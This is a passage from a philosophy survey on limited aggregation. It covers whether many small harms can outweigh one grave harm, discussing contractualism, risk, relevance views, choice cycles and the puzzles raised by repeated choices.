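He also describes Fred, who is hurrying to catch a train with the only cure for a town's headaches when he passes a baby drowning in a pond. If Fred runs on, he neither kills the baby nor intends its death, but running on seems just as wrong as killing someone to get the cure. This version is closest to the dust specks case, where the question is whom to spare.

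In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) gives a shorter argument from two judgements he expects most people to share. The first is that one person dying is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since those risks would cause five deaths on average. The second is that the five million running those risks is better than each of them having a moderate headache for 24 hours. By transitivity, one death is better than five million such headaches.

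### What each driver stands to gain

Contractualists can suggest a ninth difference. They can assess complaints ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by what happens to each person. Ex ante, a higher speed limit offers each driver shorter journeys in return for a tiny extra risk of death. If that is a good bargain for every driver, no driver has a complaint, and we have not added one person's convenience to another's. Jones and the torture victim are offered no such bargain. Norcross's revolver example doesn't remove this difference, because it still places nearly all the risk on one person. His example of pollution victims is a better reply, since people who never travel by car bear some of the risk without the benefit.

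A contractualist who takes the ex ante view can also answer the 1998 argument by rejecting its first judgement, because someone facing certain death has a far stronger complaint than anyone facing a one-in-a-million risk. But that means accepting five deaths on average to prevent one. An ex post contractualist would reject the second judgement instead. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the five million dies is over 99%, and that person's complaint is stronger than any headache sufferer's. Yet each of the five million might gladly take the risk to avoid a day of pain.

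Curran (2025) applies similar reasoning to longtermism in *Longtermism and aggregation*. Longtermists favour improving the very far future because so many people may live then. Curran argues that longtermist projects usually give each future person only a very weak claim, whether we assess claims ex ante or ex post, so sceptics about aggregation should generally help people who have much more at stake now.

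Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that neither the ex ante nor the ex post view gives contractualists what they want. If everyone faces similar risks, the principle that offers each person the best prospects is roughly the one that produces the greatest total benefit, so the ex ante view leads back to aggregation. The ex post view leads to what John Broome called "moral gridlock", because almost any useful activity will eventually kill somebody, and that person, knowing how things turn out, could veto it.

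The dust specks case can illustrate the first half of her dilemma. Suppose a lottery among all 3^^^3 people will pick the torture victim after we choose. Each person then faces either a certain speck or a one-in-3^^^3 chance of torture. People accept far greater risks whenever they cross a road, so the ex ante view favours the torture. If the lottery takes place before we choose, the victim has an overwhelming complaint and the same view favours the specks. The possible outcomes are the same in both cases, one person tortured or a speck for everyone, and only the timing of the lottery differs.

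Scanlon's own examples involve a similar shift. He insists on rescuing Jones but permits a company to build transmission towers for better television reception, even though some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. The company must take adequate precautions. Scanlon distinguishes failing to prevent accidents from withholding aid from someone who needs it. Fried thinks the real difference is that we know about Jones's pain for certain and can only predict the workers' injuries, and she sees no moral importance in that.

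She also discusses a case by Sophia Reibetanz in which a field contains an unexploded mine. Unless a bystander disarms it, one of a hundred workers is certain to suffer an injury ten times as bad as pneumonia, and nobody knows which one. Disarming it is certain to give the bystander pneumonia. If we discount each worker's complaint by its probability, it comes to 10 × 1/100, or a tenth of the bystander's. The bystander would then be permitted to leave the mine armed, which is absurd.

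In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar looks for a better way to discount, one that preserves the verdict that no number of headaches outweighs a death but still lets people drive to the shops for popcorn and chocolate. The standard method, multiplying the value of each result by its probability, doesn't preserve that verdict. Suppose that headaches count for nothing when a life is at stake and have their usual weight otherwise. If someone has a 99% chance of dying without our help, there is a 1% chance that no life is at stake and the headaches count in full. With enough headaches, that 1% outweighs the 99% chance of saving a life. The same is true at any probability of death short of certainty.

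Lazar would instead limit the protection against aggregation to people who face a high individual risk of serious harm. Lesser harms may then outweigh a small enough risk of death. But small risks add up, so if we keep planting trees beside highways because they look nice, one of them will probably contribute to a fatal crash eventually. Lazar holds that starting such a series of choices can still be permissible, as long as each choice carries a low enough risk. He acknowledges that some opponents of aggregation would refuse to start it, because over the whole series somebody will very likely die for the sake of trivial benefits.

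## Death, paralysis and headaches: which claims are relevant enough to count

Many people think that saving enough people from paralysis should come before saving one person from death, but that curing headaches should not, however many people have them. The first judgment conflicts with pairwise comparison, which implies that we should save one person from death rather than a million from paralysis, and the second conflicts with full aggregation, which implies that we should let one person die to cure enough headaches. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, 64% made both judgments, though Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, doubts that the respondents were typical even of philosophers.

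Frances Kamm's case of the sore throat suggests why the answers differ. We can save either of two dying people, and if we choose the second we can also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat shouldn't break the tie, although Scanlon let an extra life break a tie between two equal claims. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin 2017) summarises her Principle of Irrelevant Utilities as the view that some gains and losses are too small to include in a decision when others have much more at stake. Scanlon similarly suggests that if a lesser harm isn't "relevant" to a greater one, we should always prevent the greater harm, however many people face the lesser one.

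### How far people may favour themselves

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this idea into a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has five clauses:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off the person would be without it.
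4. A claim is relevant if, and only if, it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
5. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

To explain what "strong enough" means, Voorhoeve asks how far people may favour themselves. Suppose a man is about to become paraplegic and a stranger has a terminal illness. The man can cure only one, and nobody else can help. Curing the stranger would be admirable, but the man may cure himself instead. A claim against paraplegia is therefore relevant to a claim against death. If the man were only about to get a headache, he could not justify curing it and letting the stranger die, so a claim against a headache is irrelevant to a claim against death.

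Steuwer concludes from this that people with headaches can't complain when a rescuer saves a stranger's life instead of curing them. None of them would have been entitled to cure their own headache if a stranger would die as a result, and the rescuer has no special reason to favour them. Even from their own points of view, the dying person comes first. People facing paraplegia don't have to accept that priority, and Voorhoeve lets numbers count where such a conflict remains.

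John Halstead objected that the headache sufferers agree only if we compare each headache with the death separately, which defenders of addition refuse to do. Voorhoeve replies that he assumes, rather than tries to justify, that one-to-one comparison has some moral weight, as adding up claims also does. He then asks which departures from one-to-one comparison would be the most serious. This won't persuade Norcross, but it gives people who find both methods plausible a reason to draw the line between relevant and irrelevant claims in one place rather than another.

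Under this test, claims to avoid a dust speck are irrelevant when weighed against a claim to avoid 50 years of torture, because nobody may leave a stranger to be tortured to keep a speck out of their own eye. Even 3^^^3 such claims add nothing to the total, so we should spare the torture victim. Specks would still count against something slight, such as a stubbed toe, and enough of them would outweigh it.

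### Going round in a circle

The spectrum between torture and specks is harder for a relevance view to handle. In the water example, the view implies that the larger group takes priority at every step down from 200 degrees. But it also implies that one person at 200 degrees takes priority over any number of people at 100 degrees, so the verdicts form a cycle.

Mann's *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (2022) gives a cycle with only three options: saving one person from death, 100 people from serious injury, or a million people from headaches. Mann assumes that 100 serious injuries outweigh a death and that 1,000 headaches outweigh a serious injury, but that headaches are irrelevant to death. On these assumptions, we should save the hundred rather than the one, the million rather than the hundred, and the one rather than the million.

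Tomlin thinks that a cycle in what we should choose is much less troubling than a cycle of outcomes in which each is worse than the next. Even utilitarians should accept cycles in what to choose. Suppose a utilitarian has a prize for one of three candidates, and onlookers would be happiest if A won and least happy if C won. But losing to A in particular would make C so miserable that C should get the prize if A is the only rival. The utilitarian should then choose C over A, A over B and B over C. A utilitarian could reply that giving A the prize over B is a different option from giving A the prize over C, because only the second upsets C. But a defender of relevance can equally say that curing headaches while someone dies is a different option from curing them while someone suffers a serious injury.

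So one can consistently hold that "worse than" is transitive and "ought to be saved over" isn't. Norcross's sequence would then show at most that the specks are the worse outcome, and wouldn't settle whom we should spare.

When all three of Mann's groups need help at once, Voorhoeve compares each claim with the strongest claim that any other option would satisfy. The headaches then don't count, and we should save the hundred from serious injury. But if the dying person can't be saved, the headaches count again and we should help the million. Norcross, Parfit and Halstead find this perplexing, because rescuers would have to find out whether they could save someone they weren't going to save anyway.

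Voorhoeve answers with an example based on one of Kamm's. You have a spare room, and you may decline to take in an asylum seeker for a few months because it would disrupt your life. Then a friend whom you once promised a long stay asks to come. You may no longer keep the room empty, since that would break your promise just for comfort. But you may still refuse your friend and take in the asylum seeker, which does far more good. The friend's request changes what you may do even though you turn it down. In the same way, the dying person's claim can rule out curing the headaches even if it isn't strong enough to require saving that person.

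The example makes Voorhoeve's answer much less strange, but Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve doesn't solve the problems that cycles create. Mann proposes instead that a claim can be a reason to choose an option over one alternative but not over every other.

Relevance views also keep some of the abruptness that made lexical thresholds hard to accept. Somewhere below 200 degrees there must be a temperature at which enough people could outweigh the one person at 200, while a hundredth of a degree lower no number could. Voorhoeve can at least say what changes at this cutoff, which is that people below it may no longer put themselves before the stranger at 200. The cutoff also moves with the strongest claim, so it doesn't divide all harms into two classes. But it is still hard to believe that a hundredth of a degree could make so much difference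 to what people may do.

### A dying person in the wrong boat

In these examples, everyone in a group faces the same harm. Tomlin found that relevance views have much more serious problems when people in the same group face different harms. He assumes that ten cases of severe impairment outweigh one death and that ten cases of mild impairment outweigh one case of severe impairment, but that mild impairment is irrelevant to death. To illustrate his cases, suppose a claim against death has a weight of 99, a claim against severe impairment 10 and a claim against mild impairment 2.

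The problem arises because "strongest competing claim" in Voorhoeve's fourth clause could mean the strongest claim in the opposing group or the strongest claim in either group.

Suppose first that a claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim in the opposing group. Group A is one dying person and group B is ten people facing severe impairment, and B's claims outweigh A's by 100 to 99. Now one person facing mild impairment joins A, and a billion people facing mild impairment join B. The mild claim in A counts because the strongest claim in B is a severe impairment. The billion mild claims in B don't count because the strongest claim in A is a death. A's claims now outweigh B's by 101 to 100, even though B gained a billion times as many people with the same complaint. Respect for the dying person can't explain the change. Saving the ten instead wasn't disrespectful,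 so it is hard to see why saving the same ten and a billion others would be.

If the strongest claim in either group determines which claims count, all mild impairments are treated alike, but another problem arises. Suppose a lifeboat is heading to 100 people facing mild impairment instead of ten facing severe impairment, because the hundred's claims outweigh the ten's by 200 to 100. The crew then learn that a dying person is with the hundred. Mild impairment is irrelevant to death, so the hundred's claims no longer count, and the ten outweigh the dying person by 100 to 99. On this view, the crew should turn around, even though they could have saved the dying person along with everyone they were already going to save.

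Tomlin was prepared to accept the relevance view until he thought of these cases. He considers two more complicated rules for deciding which claims to compare, finds similar faults in both, and fears that no rule can avoid them all.

Tadros (2019) proposes a solution in *Localized Restricted Aggregation*. On this localized view, small harms can't count against preventing a much larger one, but they can cancel other reasons for preventing it. In Tomlin's first case, the billion mild impairments can't count against the death, but they can cancel the one mild impairment in group A. That leaves one death against ten severe impairments, so B still wins. The lifeboat can also keep going, because the hundred mild impairments outweigh the ten severe ones, leaving nothing to weigh against the death.

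### Merging the wards

A localized view needs a rule for which claims cancel which. Joe Horton argued in 2018 that every form of limited aggregation faces a fatal dilemma. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart 2024) explains the dilemma with hospital wards. Hart's version has four harms, from most to least severe: death, paraplegia, the loss of a limb and the loss of a finger. Two claims to avoid one harm balance one claim to avoid the next more severe harm. Claims are relevant to harms up to two levels above their own, so claims to avoid losing a finger count against all claims except those to avoid death.

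| One side | Other side | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|
| 1 death | 5 lost limbs | The limbs, since 4 would balance a death |
| 100 paraplegias | 1,000 lost fingers | The fingers, since 400 would balance the paraplegias |
| 1 death | 1,000 lost fingers | The person dying, since fingers are irrelevant |
| 100 paraplegias | 5 lost limbs | The people facing paraplegia |
| 1 death and 100 paraplegias | 5 lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers | Disputed |

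Suppose that in the disputed case we deal with the strongest claim first. The five limbs outweigh the death, the fingers then outweigh the paraplegias, and we should save the limbs and fingers. But imagine that the hospital director at first had only the dying person and the thousand people losing fingers to choose between, and was about to help the dying person. A hundred people facing paraplegia then arrive in the dying person's ward, and five people losing limbs arrive in the other. On this approach, the director should now switch wards, even though the dying person's ward gained more patients than the other, with worse injuries.

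Suppose instead that we save the dying person and the people facing paraplegia. In the first two rows of the table, a different ward took priority over each of these groups. Merging the two lower-priority wards, and merging the two that took priority over them, has reversed the order of priority.

Hart agrees with Horton that switching wards would be absurd, but thinks that a limited aggregationist can avoid it and accept the reversal when wards merge. The third and fourth rows contain the same four groups as the first two, paired differently, and there the dying person and the people facing paraplegia win. Any decision in the disputed case will therefore reverse one set of results. Anyone who thinks that lost limbs can outweigh a death but lost fingers cannot has to accept some such reversal, so switching wards gains them nothing.

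Hart proposes matching each claim, where possible, with the relevant claim closest to it in strength. The paraplegias then cancel the lost limbs, nothing relevant outweighs the death, and we should save the dying person's side. Hart argues that this is also easier to justify to those who lose, since we compare their injuries with similar ones. Steuwer would give the dying person a veto over counting any type of claim irrelevant to hers if counting it would prevent her rescue. That also excludes the fingers here, though Hart thinks Steuwer's view still leads to a version of the absurd switch in other cases. In a 2024 chapter, Peter Graham proposes another limited view, on which we balance claims in sequence.

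Horton had an answer to those who accept the reversal. Suppose two buttons on your left save either the dying person or the limbs, and two on your right save either the people facing paraplegia or the fingers. If your arms are too short to reach both sides at once, you should save the limbs and then the fingers. If they were slightly longer, you could press two buttons together and save the other groups instead. Hart replies that what you should do depends on whether one choice restricts the other, not on arm length. One choice does restrict the other when, for example, saving the limbs means saving everyone else in the same ward. This reply removes the dependence on arm length, but two unrestricted choices can still produce a combined result that we ought not to choose all at once.

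### One choice after another

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses repeated choices to argue against all such views. You should cure someone's headache by snapping your fingers even if there is a one-in-*N* chance that this kills somebody, where *N* is enormous. Suppose a corridor has *N* buttons, each of which cures one headache and gives somebody else a ticket in an *N*-ticket lottery whose winner dies. Pressing any one button seems just like snapping your fingers, but pressing them all cures *N* headaches and certainly kills someone, which a relevance view forbids. The same argument works with specks and torture.

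Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the problem doesn't depend on risk. Suppose 20 arms outweigh a life and 20 fingers outweigh an arm, but fingers are irrelevant to lives. A rescuer knows in advance of three choices:

| Day | Choice | What a relevance view favours |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives or 40 arms | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms or 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers or 1 life | 1 life |

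The opposite choices would have saved twice as many lives, twice as many arms and twice as many fingers.

Wu responds by rejecting the assumption that what is right in each choice on its own must be right for the whole series. Other parts of ordinary morality also conflict with this assumption. It seems that you should always suffer one more second of great pain to spare a hundred people an hour of it, no matter how long you will suffer anyway. But nobody has to suffer for decades to spare others an hour each.

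That makes the assumption doubtful, but the rescuer still knew on Monday what was coming and saved half as many people from each harm as they could have. The defender should say that the rescuer has to plan the three choices together, so the right choice on Monday depends on what will happen later in the week. Defenders of lexical thresholds had to accept something similar about choices in other galaxies.

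Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, describes a single choice in which a relevance view seems to conflict with what everyone affected would want. A ship has medicine that could save one person from death on island A, 1,000 people from losing an arm on B, or a million people from losing a finger on C. In dense fog, the captain knows only that three possibilities are equally likely: the ship is close to A and further from B, close to B and further from C, or close to C and further from A. The remaining island is out of reach in each case. A relevance view favours the further island in all three cases, so it seems that the captain should head there without knowing which island it is. But all 1,001,001 islanders would want the ship to go to the closer island, because each has a one-in-three chance of rescue either way and would avoid a stressful delay.

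On an ex post relevance view, the captain should go to the further island, and on an ex ante view, to the closer one. Kowalczyk leaves the choice between these views to defenders of limited aggregation. The ex ante answer seems better here, because a view that Voorhoeve and Steuwer base on each person's own standpoint can hardly justify doing what everyone would vote against. But Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues against the most popular versions of both views that we should sometimes prevent a small risk that a great many people will suffer serious harm rather than save a few people from certainly suffering the same harm.

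Relevance views remain in dispute. Mann (2026), in *The Relevance View*, still starts from the conviction that weaker claims can together outweigh a stronger one in some cases but not others. Wu, who earlier defended relevance views against Horton, now argues in a draft, *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, that they are an unstable compromise. Wu considers a case in which a googol people (1 followed by 100 zeros) each wait a few extra minutes for a show because the stage manager was careless. If this matters enormously, our intuitions about vast numbers of small harms are badly wrong, and we shouldn't trust them when they favour rescuing a collapsed stagehand over starting the show on time. If it matters little, that is presumably because harms to different people never add up, even serious ones. Wu prefers the second answer.

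A defender of relevance views can accept the first answer and still favour rescuing the stagehand. The delay may be enormously bad in total, but Voorhoeve's test depends only on whether one member of the audience could justify leaving the stagehand on the floor to avoid a few minutes' wait. We can judge that without any intuition about a googol people, or about 3^^^3.
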